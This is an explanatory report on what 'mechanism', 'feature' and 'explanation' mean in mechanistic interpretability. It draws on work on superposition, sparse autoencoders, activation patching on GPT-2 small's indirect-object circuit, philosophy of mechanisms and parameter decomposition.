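# What counts as a mechanism, a feature or a satisfactory explanation in AI interpretability

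## Networks, activations and the three disputed words

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the computations inside a trained neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. Engineers write the training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network does well at its task. Nobody decides what any particular weight is for, so researchers work backwards from the finished network. They describe what they find as mechanisms (how the network does something), features (what its internal numbers stand for) and explanations, but they disagree about what each of these words means.

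### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Tokens with higher logits are more probable.

Between the input and the logits, the model holds one long list of numbers for each token position. The list begins as a representation of the token and its place in the text, and every layer then adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, a view that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. If $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and we leave out a normalisation step, then

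$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \text{MLP}_\ell\big(h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big).$$

The attention term is a sum over several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, a head computes weights over that position and the earlier ones, takes a weighted sum of what it reads there, and adds the result to the stream. Researchers say a head "attends" to the positions with high weights. The other term comes from a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. It expands the list into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and compresses the result back to the original length. Since the stream is a sum, a researcher can ask what each head or MLP contributed to it.

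Activations are all the numbers that the network computes while processing an input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A neuron is one entry in the MLP's expanded list. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for places like this, where the architecture gives single entries a special status. In the MLP, they have that status because the nonlinear function acts on each entry separately. The residual stream has no neurons in this sense, because one could rotate its axes, undo the rotation in the neighbouring weights, and have exactly the same model.

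### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Some neurons stand for one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A researcher who sees that this neuron is active learns little about what the model is doing.

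The leading account of polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. On this account, each feature has its own direction in activation space (the space whose axes are the individual activations), and these directions overlap. To show that this can happen, Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network in 2022 to compress five artificial features into two numbers and then recover them. When all five were usually present, the network gave each of the two most important features its own axis and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

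The drawback of the pentagon is interference. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also looks like its neighbour at about 0.31 of full strength (the cosine of the angle), and the network has to tolerate or filter out this false signal. The arrangement is worthwhile only if features are sparse, i.e. rarely present, because then they seldom interfere with each other. Larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$.

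This demonstrates superposition in toy networks. It is less certain whether superposition causes polysemantic neurons in large models, and Bricken and colleagues give an example of polysemanticity without it. Suppose a single neuron can only be on or off, and there are four mutually exclusive, equally common features, each followed by a different token. If the neuron is on for only one feature, the lowest achievable prediction loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it is on for two of the four, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

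### What a sparse autoencoder does

If features are overlapping directions, then looking at neurons one by one will not find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to look for such directions. It takes an activation vector $x$ and rewrites it as a sum of entries from a large learned dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has a fixed direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i(x) \geq 0$ that depends on the input:

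$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, which measures how far the SAE's output is from the original activations. The second is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero so that only a few latents are active on any one input. The researcher sets $\lambda$ to control the trade-off between the two.

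Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its MLP. They trained SAEs of many sizes on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. Many of its latents are far easier to describe than the neurons. Anthropic's plain-language summary of the work, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, lists separate latents for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text.

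The loss contains no term for how understandable a latent is or how it affects the model's output, so researchers have to check both afterwards. For the same reason, this report distinguishes "latent" from "feature". A latent is whatever the training run produced, and whether it is also a feature depends on what one thinks a feature is.

### Ablation and patching on one task

To find out whether a part of the network matters for some behaviour, researchers intervene by changing activations and watching the output. One task has become a standard test case. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, named this task indirect object identification and studied it in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. Across 100,000 such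 sentences, built from 15 templates, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference between the two logits was 3.56, and this logit difference is the usual score for the task. Researchers were still using the same task and model in 2026, for instance in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*.

Ablation removes a part's contribution, most crudely by setting its output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts may depend on the part's usual average. Wang and colleagues instead replaced each head's output with its mean over similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar but removes the information about which name occurs twice. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) also describes adding noise and resampling, which replaces the part's activations with those from other inputs and averages the effects.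 Averaging the effects of many substitutions can give a different result from substituting one average.

Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Suppose the clean prompt is the Mary and John sentence, and the corrupted prompt replaces the second "John" with "Anna", so that no name repeats. A researcher can copy a head's clean activation into the corrupted run and see whether the preference for "Mary" returns, or copy the corrupted activation into the clean run and see whether the preference disappears. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), restoring the behaviour shows that the patched activations were sufficient for it, and breaking the behaviour shows that they were necessary. The two tests can disagree, for example when either of two heads can supply the name on its own. Patching in one head's clean activation then restores the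 answer, but corrupting one head doesn't change it, because the other still works.

Wang and colleagues also patched single routes between parts, working backwards from the logits to find the heads that mattered. The result is a circuit, a subgraph of the network's computation that is supposed to produce the behaviour. Theirs has 26 heads in 7 classes, and its main line runs as follows:

1. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Induction Heads deliver the same signal by another route, with help from Previous Token Heads.
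2. At the final "to", four S-Inhibition Heads (S for subject) pick up this signal and use it to turn the next heads' attention away from "John".
3. Three Name Mover Heads, in the last few layers, attend to the name that is left and copy it to the output.

This matches an algorithm that a person might write: list the names, remove the repeated one, and output the other. Two other classes of head fit it less well. Negative Name Mover Heads reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Backup Name Mover Heads do little until someone ablates the ordinary Name Movers, then take over their function. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

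The model kept 87% of its logit difference when every head outside the circuit was mean-ablated. That is a good score, but a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads scored about as well. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal would make the circuit and the full model behave differently. Removing some of these sets made their logit differences diverge by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference. The researchers left the MLPs unexplained, though the model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated.

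### Three sentences and what they leave undefined

Findings like these reach readers in short sentences, and the trouble with the vocabulary shows up there. Three sentences that a paper might contain:

- **"This head is the mechanism."** Undefined: whether a mechanism is a part that affects the output, the operation which that part performs, or the whole arrangement of parts.
- **"This latent is the honesty feature."** Undefined: whether the latent has to track honesty in the text or cause honesty in the output, and why there should be only one such feature.
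- **"This circuit explains the behaviour."** Undefined: on which inputs, and how much of the behaviour the circuit may leave unexplained.

A Name Mover Head is a candidate mechanism. Patching it changes the logit difference, so it is causally relevant. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish knowing that a component is causally relevant from knowing its causal role, since the same effect is compatible with several accounts of what the component does. Wang and colleagues also had evidence about the role, because they found that the Name Movers copy the name they attend to in over 95% of tests, compared with less than 20% for an average head. But a head that copies names gives the right answer only if something else keeps it from copying "John". Hu and colleagues would also want to know how the components' roles depend on each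 other before calling anything a mechanism, whereas on a looser usage the patching result alone is enough.

The honesty example comes from Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, who argue that "Is this the honesty feature?" has no definite answer until someone names the quantity that would settle it. That quantity could be how well the latent predicts honest statements in a body of text, or how much the output changes when a researcher turns the latent up. The two can give different answers, since Joshi and colleagues point to directions that predict a property accurately but fail to control it. Published definitions of "feature" don't settle the question either, because three papers from February 2026 give three different ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a feature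 as a direction in activation space that corresponds to an interpretable concept. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) includes any component that represents model internals in a way people can understand, whether or not it is a direction. Joshi and colleagues define a feature as a subspace, whether or not people can interpret it, so a direction that nobody can interpret counts as a feature only under their definition.

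As for "explains the behaviour", *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats every mechanistic explanation as relative to a particular behaviour and distribution of examples. In the name task, Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that repeats the *right* name ("Mary had a good day"), and the model's rate of preferring the wrong name rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. They got the idea from their knowledge of the circuit, which counts in the circuit's favour. But on these new sentences the S-Inhibition Heads also attend to the second "Mary", which the original analysis does not cover. The circuit may therefore explain how GPT-2 small completes the 15 templates without explaining how it identifies indirect objects in general.

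Joshi and colleagues observe that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" refer to different quantities and different kinds of intervention from one paper to the next, which makes results hard to compare. Barez and colleagues make a similar complaint about "concept", "feature" and even "mechanistic interpretability", and they list what it means to understand a neural network mechanistically as an open problem. They note that a label such as "previous-token copier" partly reflects the choices of the person who applied it, and that several descriptions at different levels of detail can fit the same causal evidence. They leave open whether researchers should accept more than one of those descriptions as valid or expect a single correct one.

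## What researchers mean by a mechanism

Philosophers of science were arguing about the word "mechanism" well before anyone applied it to neural networks. They wanted an account of explanation that fits the work of biologists and neuroscientists, who often take a system apart and show how its parts produce its behaviour. Interpretability researchers try to do much the same with neural networks, but they disagree about how much they have to show before they can say they have found a mechanism.

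### Parts, activities and organisation

In a well-known definition from 2000, Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver described mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes". Other philosophers disagreed about details, such as whether a mechanism has to work regularly or serve a function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) collects these definitions, along with a minimal version that Stuart Glennan and others adopted to capture what the definitions share. In this version, a mechanism for a phenomenon is a set of parts that are responsible for it because of what they do, how they interact and how they are arranged. In the greenhouse effect, for example, the parts include the sun, the Earth and the atmosphere. The Earth gives off infrared radiation, certain gases absorb it, and the parts are arranged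 so that the atmosphere surrounds the Earth.

The name task in GPT-2 small fits this pattern. The phenomenon is the model's preference for "Mary", the parts are attention heads, and their activities are attending and copying. The organisation includes the order of the steps, since the S-Inhibition Heads have to act before the Name Mover Heads. On the philosophers' account, a Name Mover Head is only part of the mechanism, however large its effect.

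In his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed a test for whether something belongs to a mechanism. Suppose a system does one thing and a candidate component does another. The component's activity belongs to the mechanism for the system's behaviour if:

1. the component is part of the system;
2. intervening on the component's activity can change the system's behaviour;
3. intervening on the system's behaviour can change the component's activity.

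Craver called this mutual manipulability. The third condition helps separate components from background conditions. Stopping someone's heart would prevent them from completing a memory test, but giving them the test barely changes what their heart does, so the heart isn't part of the memory mechanism. Philosophers dispute whether anyone can cleanly intervene on a whole system's behaviour, since doing so always changes some of its parts too. With a neural network, researchers can approximate such an intervention by changing the prompt.

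Ablating a component tests only the second condition. A layer that the model needs for every task would pass an ablation test on the name task, much as the heart passes the memory test. To check the third condition for a Name Mover Head, a researcher could change the sentence so that no name repeats and see whether the head attends differently.

Interventions matter here because, on James Woodward's view, one thing causes another if, roughly, one could change the second by intervening on the first. A good model of a mechanism therefore lets us work out how the output would vary if someone changed a component or its input. Woodward also required modularity, meaning that one can change how one component behaves without changing the rules that govern the others. The Backup Name Mover Heads show that whether a model meets this requirement depends on how it describes the components. If we describe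 these heads as contributing little, the description becomes false when someone ablates the ordinary Name Movers. But the ablation doesn't change the backup heads' weights, so a fuller description of how they respond to their inputs would still hold. Glennan's minimal definition of a mechanism doesn't require modularity.

The philosopher Eric Hochstein argues in *Mechanistic Mayhem* that many disputes about mechanisms come from confusing three things: mechanisms in the world, representations of them (such as models and diagrams), and mechanistic explanations, which are answers to "why" questions that refer to mechanisms. He argues that localising and breaking down are methods for studying a mechanism, so scientists' failure to break brains down into neatly localised parts doesn't show, as some have claimed, that brains aren't mechanistic. He also argues that a good explanation may need several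 models that each simplify the mechanism in a different way, so a model that includes more of the mechanism doesn't necessarily explain it better.

"Circuit" can cause the same confusion, since it can mean either some attention heads in GPT-2 or a diagram of them in a paper. If ablating a head outside the diagram changes the output, the diagram may be wrong, but that doesn't show that the network has no mechanism for the task.

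Hochstein also discusses Lauren Ross's distinction between mechanisms and pathways in biology. A pathway traces which things are causally connected, whereas a mechanism shows how one thing causes another. By that standard, many published circuits look more like pathways, since patching alone doesn't show what an attention head computes.

### What makes interpretability "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four senses of the word "mechanistic", two technical and two cultural. In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research finds causal mechanisms inside the network that explain at least part of how it turns input into output. In the broad technical sense, it is any research that describes a model's internals. In the narrow cultural sense, it is any research by the mechanistic interpretability community, and in the broad cultural sense, it is all interpretability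 research, especially on language models.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which first appeared in a series of posts on image classifiers that he and other OpenAI researchers began in 2020. At the time, most interpretability work on images used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification. These maps were increasingly criticized, and Olah wanted a name that distinguished the study of circuits from them. In 2021, researchers from this group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Natural language processing already had an interpretability community, which had held its own workshop since 2018 and was studying neurons, attention patterns and internal representations. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the cultural senses of the term to this split. "Mechanistic" came to indicate which community a paper's authors belonged to, and researchers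 from the older community later had financial and social reasons to adopt the label too.

The cultural senses may be useful to historians, but we can't use them to judge whether a result is good, since two groups could run the same experiment and only one would count as doing mechanistic work. The technical senses at least concern the research itself. Some researchers want a stricter version of the narrow technical sense, which requires a complete causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most early work in the field. For instance, induction heads help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by finding what followed "A" earlier, but a complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises the repeating pattern and turns what the heads find into a prediction.

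Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also set a strict standard. They define the field by the explanations it seeks, which have to meet four conditions:

- *Model-level.* The explanation concerns the neural network and not the software around it. This excludes explaining an AI system's behaviour by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.
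- *Ontic.* The explanation refers to things that really exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but fails because there is no aether.
- *Causal-mechanistic.* The explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps. This excludes correlations (ice cream sales rise with shark attacks), purposes (the heart exists to pump blood) and general laws (the rod expanded because metals expand when heated).
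- *Falsifiable.* Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't spell this one out, but on the usual meaning it excludes explanations that no experiment could count against.

The second and third conditions are the hardest to meet. Researchers can't tell that a feature is real just by looking at it, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument from the philosophy of science. They argue that if an explanation successfully predicts a network's activations at every layer, and interventions confirm it, it would be a miracle if the explanation were badly wrong. The argument seems reasonable when the predictions are detailed and cover many inputs. It is weaker for most published circuits, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that the statistical tests researchers run may be much too weak to support the conclusion. As for gaps, Wang and colleagues' account of the name task has a large one, because it doesn't explain the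 MLPs.

Barez and colleagues are more permissive. They call an analysis mechanistic if it examines the model's internals and bases causal claims on interventions, which is close to Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow technical sense. They define a mechanism as the organisation of activations, representational units or transformations that together produce a particular behaviour. A circuit is then a common way to describe a mechanism. This is consistent with Hochstein's distinction between a mechanism and a representation of one, and it doesn't require the description to be complete.

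The drawback of this definition is that it doesn't specify how good the description has to be. Barez and colleagues distinguish two kinds of circuit research with different standards. In one, researchers look for a minimal set of components that reproduces a behaviour across a dataset, as Wang and colleagues did. In the other, they trace how features interact to produce the output for a single prompt. The second kind could produce a detailed account of one prompt that is wrong for another.

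### Mechanisms as components of the weights

All the definitions so far allow a mechanism to consist of heads, layers or activations. Another group of researchers looks for mechanisms in the weights themselves. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, reason that whatever mechanisms a network learns in training must be somewhere in its weights. If we write all the weights as one long vector $\theta^*$, then a mechanism is another vector of the same length, and the mechanisms add up to the whole:

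$$\theta^* \approx \sum_c P_c.$$

Suppose a network uses one mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue. The numbers that store it may be scattered over many neurons and several layers, but Braun and colleagues contend that a single vector $P_c$ picks them all out. Removing $P_c$ should change the output on prompts that require the fact and leave it unchanged on all others.

There are endless ways to split a vector into a sum, so Braun and colleagues impose three criteria:

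- *Faithfulness.* The components sum to the network's actual weights. This is stricter than matching the network's outputs, because different weights can produce the same outputs.
- *Minimality.* The network needs as few components as possible on any one input.
- *Simplicity.* Each component involves as little computational machinery as possible. In practice this means spanning few layers, and having low rank (roughly, acting on few directions) within each one.

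If components did not have to be simple, a researcher could treat the whole network as a single component. The minimality requirement rules out listing the neurons one by one, which would be accurate but long, and many of the neurons would be polysemantic.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, and recovered those mechanisms with small errors. They thought that meeting the three criteria would justify a claim to have identified a network's mechanisms. A follow-up, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), defines a network's mechanisms as any components that meet the criteria.

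But the three criteria are too weak. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample. For every input $x$ in the training data, one can invent a component $\theta_x$ that gives the right output for $x$ by itself, and declare it unnecessary for every other input. One then adds a last component that makes the components add up to the required total. This decomposition reproduces every training output exactly and needs only one component per input, but it is just a lookup table that one could build without looking inside the network.

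Bushnaq and colleagues therefore add a fourth criterion, mechanistic faithfulness. Removing *any combination* of the unnecessary components, wholly or partly, should leave the output unchanged. The lookup table fails because leaving some of the other invented components in place would interfere with the right answer. Since nobody can test every combination, they train an adversary to search for the ones that change the output most.

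When applied to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, the method produced about 10,000 active subcomponents, each confined to one weight matrix. The model needed about 205 of them per token on average. Many of the subcomponents in the attention layers span several heads. If these are the real units, researchers who ablate one head at a time are removing only parts of them.

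The results are mixed. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the subcomponents that their method marked as important for each token, the model's prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The fourth criterion also holds only against a weak adversary. With 20 search steps, the adversary could change the model's output distribution by 0.83, measured by KL divergence, and with 320 steps by 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is too strict a requirement, since an adversary can exploit random noise in parts that are barely in use, but they don't know how much robustness is enough. They describe components that meet all the criteria as strong *candidates* for mechanisms, if one first accepts that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

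There are two further reasons for caution. First, the method assumes that a network uses only a small share of its mechanisms on each input. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* doubted that transformers are sparse in this way, but wouldn't be surprised if small ones had sparse explanations. Second, more than one decomposition may meet the criteria. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tries to narrow the choice by tying each component to the activation features it reads or writes. The paper applies its method to Qwen-3-8B, a much larger model, and recovers mechanisms behind the name-task circuit.

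These researchers also use "mechanism" for something smaller than the philosophers do. Braun and colleagues want each component to be a basic unit, not a combination of units, so it is more like a *part* in Glennan's sense. To explain a behaviour, Bushnaq and colleagues still had to trace how the subcomponents affect each other, and they say this tracing doesn't yet explain the computation.

### A probe, an ablated head and a steering vector

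The definitions are easier to compare on specific results. Consider three:

- A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's activations. Suppose one does so accurately.
- A researcher ablates an attention head, and the model gets worse at the name task.
- A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activations while the model runs. Suppose adding one makes the model's answers more cheerful.

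Probing shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Any definition of a mechanism that requires a causal claim therefore excludes probing. According to Barez and colleagues, probing can become mechanistic if researchers then intervene along the direction the probe found.

The ablated head passes the causal test, but it is at most one part of a mechanism, and the test doesn't show what the head does. The head also fails Ayonrinde and Jaburi's third condition until someone describes the steps before and after it. Under the weight-based definition, its weights would have to meet the same criteria as any other component's.

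The steering vector is the hardest case. It has a causal effect, and Barez and colleagues count steering as an intervention. But the researcher added the vector, and the model may never use that direction otherwise. If so, the experiment shows a way to make the model cheerful but not what normally makes it cheerful. Barez and colleagues say that changing a behaviour supports a much weaker claim than identifying its mechanism. The vector can't be a mechanism under the weight-based definition, because adding the same vector at every position amounts to changing a bias (a constant that the layer adds), which gives the network a new parameter rather than isolating an existing one.

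| What the definition requires | Linear probe | Ablated head | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any study of internals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internals plus a causal claim | Only after an intervention | Yes | Yes |
| Organised parts that produce the phenomenon | No | Possibly one part | Only if the model uses the direction unaided, and then as one part |
| Model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable | No | Not by itself | Not by itself |
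| A component of the weights | No | Only if its weights meet the criteria | No |

Craver's test suggests how to combine these results. If the activation along a direction changes with the property when researchers vary the inputs, that is evidence for his third condition, and if steering along the same direction changes the behaviour, that is evidence for his second. A direction that passes both tests is a much better candidate for a component than one that passes only one, although researchers would still want to check that the steering wasn't so strong that it pushed the activations far outside their normal range.

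### What a narrow definition leaves out

One objection to requiring causal claims is that it excludes useful work. Researchers can use probes to find where to intervene, which is why Barez and colleagues cover descriptive methods in depth even though such methods don't meet their own criteria. A monitor that reads a model's chain of thought may also catch bad behaviour even if no one understands the network.

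Ayonrinde and Jaburi reply that they don't mean "mechanistic" as praise. They expect that work on concepts and chains of thought could be useful in practice, and they separate the categories only so that people can make clear claims about what each method achieves. Defenders of a narrow definition can also argue that a broad one is worse because it excludes too little. Hochstein reports a similar worry in philosophy, where critics complain that if everything is a mechanism, appealing to mechanisms explains nothing. The broad technical sense comes close to this problem because it excludes only work that never looks inside the model, and the broad cultural sense includes even that work.

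The case for requiring a causal claim seems stronger to the extent that "mechanistic" is only a label. Calling a probe "mechanistic" invites readers to assume that the model uses what the probe found, and the probe is no less accurate if it is called "descriptive" instead. But Saphra and Wiegreffe's history suggests that the label also brings money and attention, so researchers whose work falls outside it have a legitimate complaint. That is a reason to fund good descriptive work, not to say that it identifies mechanisms. The no-gaps condition is harder to defend as a requirement for using the label, because it would exclude most of the partial findings needed to build a complete explanation.

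### Whether behaviour can be evidence for a mechanism

Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrow sense also excludes purely behavioural testing, in which researchers vary the prompts and record the outputs. This exclusion is reasonable because, as Barez and colleagues note, two models can behave identically but compute their answers in very different ways. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that it is misleading to treat behavioural and mechanistic methods as opposed.

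Williams and colleagues start from the point that a mechanism is always a mechanism *for* some phenomenon, so researchers have to study the behaviour to know what needs explaining. Behaviour also helps them choose between hypotheses. The paper recommends experiments that look for odd results in edge cases, patterns in how a model fails, and other signatures of particular algorithms. It notes that patching and ablation already rely on behaviour, since researchers usually judge an intervention by its effect on the output.

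Suppose a model completes the Mary and John sentence with "Mary". It might be removing the repeated name or just choosing the name that came first. We can tell which by swapping the two names at the start of the sentence, without looking inside the model. But if the outputs are the same either way, no set of prompts could reveal whether the model removes the repeated name with four heads or forty.

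Behavioural experiments can be evidence for a mechanism, mainly by ruling out alternative explanations, but they can't establish which parts of the model carry it out. They are most informative when the proposed mechanism makes a surprising prediction, as in Wang and colleagues' test with the extra sentence about Mary.

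## Is a feature a property of the input or a part of the network?

Interpretability researchers use "feature" for both a property of the input, such as a dog's snout in a photograph, and a part of the network that responds to it, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space. Published definitions vary partly because some describe the property and others describe the part, and partly because their requirements differ for what a property or part must do to count as a feature.

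### Three working definitions from 2022

Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in their 2022 paper on superposition, and they had doubts about all of them.

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature. This includes too much, because "cat plus car" would then be a feature just as "cat" and "car" are, and Elhage and colleagues regarded it as a mixture of features. They also noted that the same features form reliably in different models, which suggests that some functions of the input are more fundamental than others.

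Alternatively, a feature could be a property of the input that people can understand. Curves and dog snouts fit this definition, but a network may also depend on properties that nobody understands yet. Elhage and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts how proteins fold. If it discovered an important chemical structure that chemists had no concept of, it would be strange to say that the structure became a feature only once chemists understood it.

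"Toy Models of Superposition" was written with this definition in mind: a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify because sophisticated vision models reliably develop curve detectors. Properties that researchers have only seen mixed together in polysemantic neurons could also qualify, if a larger network would give each one its own neuron. The definition can include AlphaFold's hypothetical structure, and it excludes "cat plus car" as long as large networks don't dedicate a neuron to it.

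Elhage and colleagues call this definition "slightly circular". The circularity seems to come from the words "sufficiently large". If a big network still has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, a defender can reply that the network wasn't big enough, but this reply assumes we already know that cats and cars are separate features. The definition is also hard to apply, because whether a direction in GPT-2 small represents a feature depends on a much larger network that may not exist. Elhage and colleagues weren't strongly attached to it and thought researchers should avoid committing to a definition too early.

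### Definitions based on the network's computation

Another common definition of a feature comes from comparing interpretability to decompiling software, which means recovering readable source code from a compiled program. On this view, features are computational primitives, the basic variables of the algorithm that the network implements. Knowing them would help a lot in explaining the network's outputs. But a network may not implement any single clean algorithm, and if it does, researchers may fail to recognise it.

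Finding a network's true primitives can be difficult even in a toy network that does arithmetic, the kind of case where researchers have the best chance of succeeding. Researchers tested the MLP of a small network that had learned modular addition (in which numbers wrap around, like hours on a clock) on every possible input. They argued that the MLP multiplies sines and cosines that represent the two numbers, but didn't explain how. One later hypothesis was that it approximates $(x+y)^2/4$ and $(x-y)^2/4$ and takes the difference, which equals $xy$. A further analysis found that it instead approximates a trigonometric integral with the right value. These accounts describe the same outputs but different primitives.

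In practice, researchers often use a weaker definition. A feature is a salient property of the input that the network represents, where changing the representation changes the network's behaviour in a sensible way. If a latent is active on French text, and turning it up makes the model answer in French, French counts as a feature, whether it is a basic variable or something the network assembles from smaller ones. However, "salient" and "sensible" depend on what researchers notice, so AlphaFold's structure might still not qualify.

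Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts, and is causally relevant to, the presence or expression of a concept. The structure may be a direction, but they leave its exact form open. They aren't consistent about which concepts count. They introduce features as representations of *human-interpretable* concepts, yet their definition of "concept" includes units of information that have no natural human description. Only the broader definition allows AlphaFold's structure to count as a feature.

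The more inclusive reading seems better, because it would be odd for a feature to come into existence when someone names it. But it is harder to apply in practice, because researchers can only show that a structure predicts a concept if they have an independent way to tell when the concept is present. For "dog", they can look at the photograph. For a concept that nobody can describe, the only sign may be the structure's own activation, which trivially predicts itself. Researchers would need other evidence, such as a second network that responds to the same inputs.

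### Vehicle and content

In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams found both uses of "feature" within single papers. The 2020 series on image classifiers by Olah and other OpenAI researchers describes features as connected by weights, which only makes sense if features are inside the network. It also describes neurons that recognise "dog related features", which are properties of the picture. Elhage and colleagues mostly use "feature" to mean a property of the input, but sometimes apply it to curve detectors, which are parts of the network.

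Williams recommends a distinction that philosophers apply to any representation, between the *vehicle*, which does the representing, and the *content*, which is what it represents. On a map, the lines are vehicles and the streets are contents. In the name task, the content might be "John has already appeared", and the vehicle is whatever the Duplicate Token Heads write into the residual stream to carry it. The S-Inhibition Heads can respond only to the vehicle, but we need the content to understand why their response helps the model answer correctly.

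Distinguishing content from vehicle resolves part of the dispute. All three of Elhage and colleagues' definitions describe contents, whereas Barez and colleagues describe a vehicle, as do Joshi and colleagues when they define a feature as a subspace. Someone who says that features are properties and someone who says they are directions may therefore agree on every fact about the network. The distinction also separates two research questions. One is whether a vision model represents dogs or just fluffy things. The other is whether it represents them with individual neurons or with other directions, and in which layers.

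Williams and colleagues also ask the harder question of what makes a vehicle represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. It could be the vehicle's relationship to inputs, outputs, training examples or other vehicles. Some philosophers appeal to structure instead, much as the distances between points on a map correspond to distances between places. Another question is what kind of content a vehicle has. The philosopher David Chalmers has pointed out that general talk of features obscures the difference between representing a thing, such as Paris, and a whole fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

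A commenter on Williams's post thought that researchers more easily overlook a different distinction, between features found by their local statistical properties and features found by their effect on the whole computation. The SAEs described earlier find features the first way, because their loss ignores what later layers do. Both approaches produce candidate vehicles, so we can't use the distinction between vehicle and content to decide which approach to trust.

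### Harding's conditions for representing a property

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, gives three conditions for saying that activations represent a property, and a way to test each one:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. To test this, a researcher trains a probe to predict the property from the activations and checks it on new inputs.
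- **Use.** The network uses this information to perform its task. To test this, the researcher removes the information from the activations, leaves everything else in them unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property. To test this, the researcher finds an input where they seem to be wrong, changes them to indicate the truth, and checks whether the output improves.

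The information test has a simple justification. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activations, the information they share is

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once one knows the activations. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than the remaining uncertainty. A probe with a low loss therefore guarantees that the remaining uncertainty is low too.

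But something can carry information about a thing without representing it. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that a map of Toronto carries information about which ink was available at the factory that printed it. The map doesn't represent the ink, because nobody uses that information to navigate. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) likewise recommends that researchers specify whether a claim is about information or about use.

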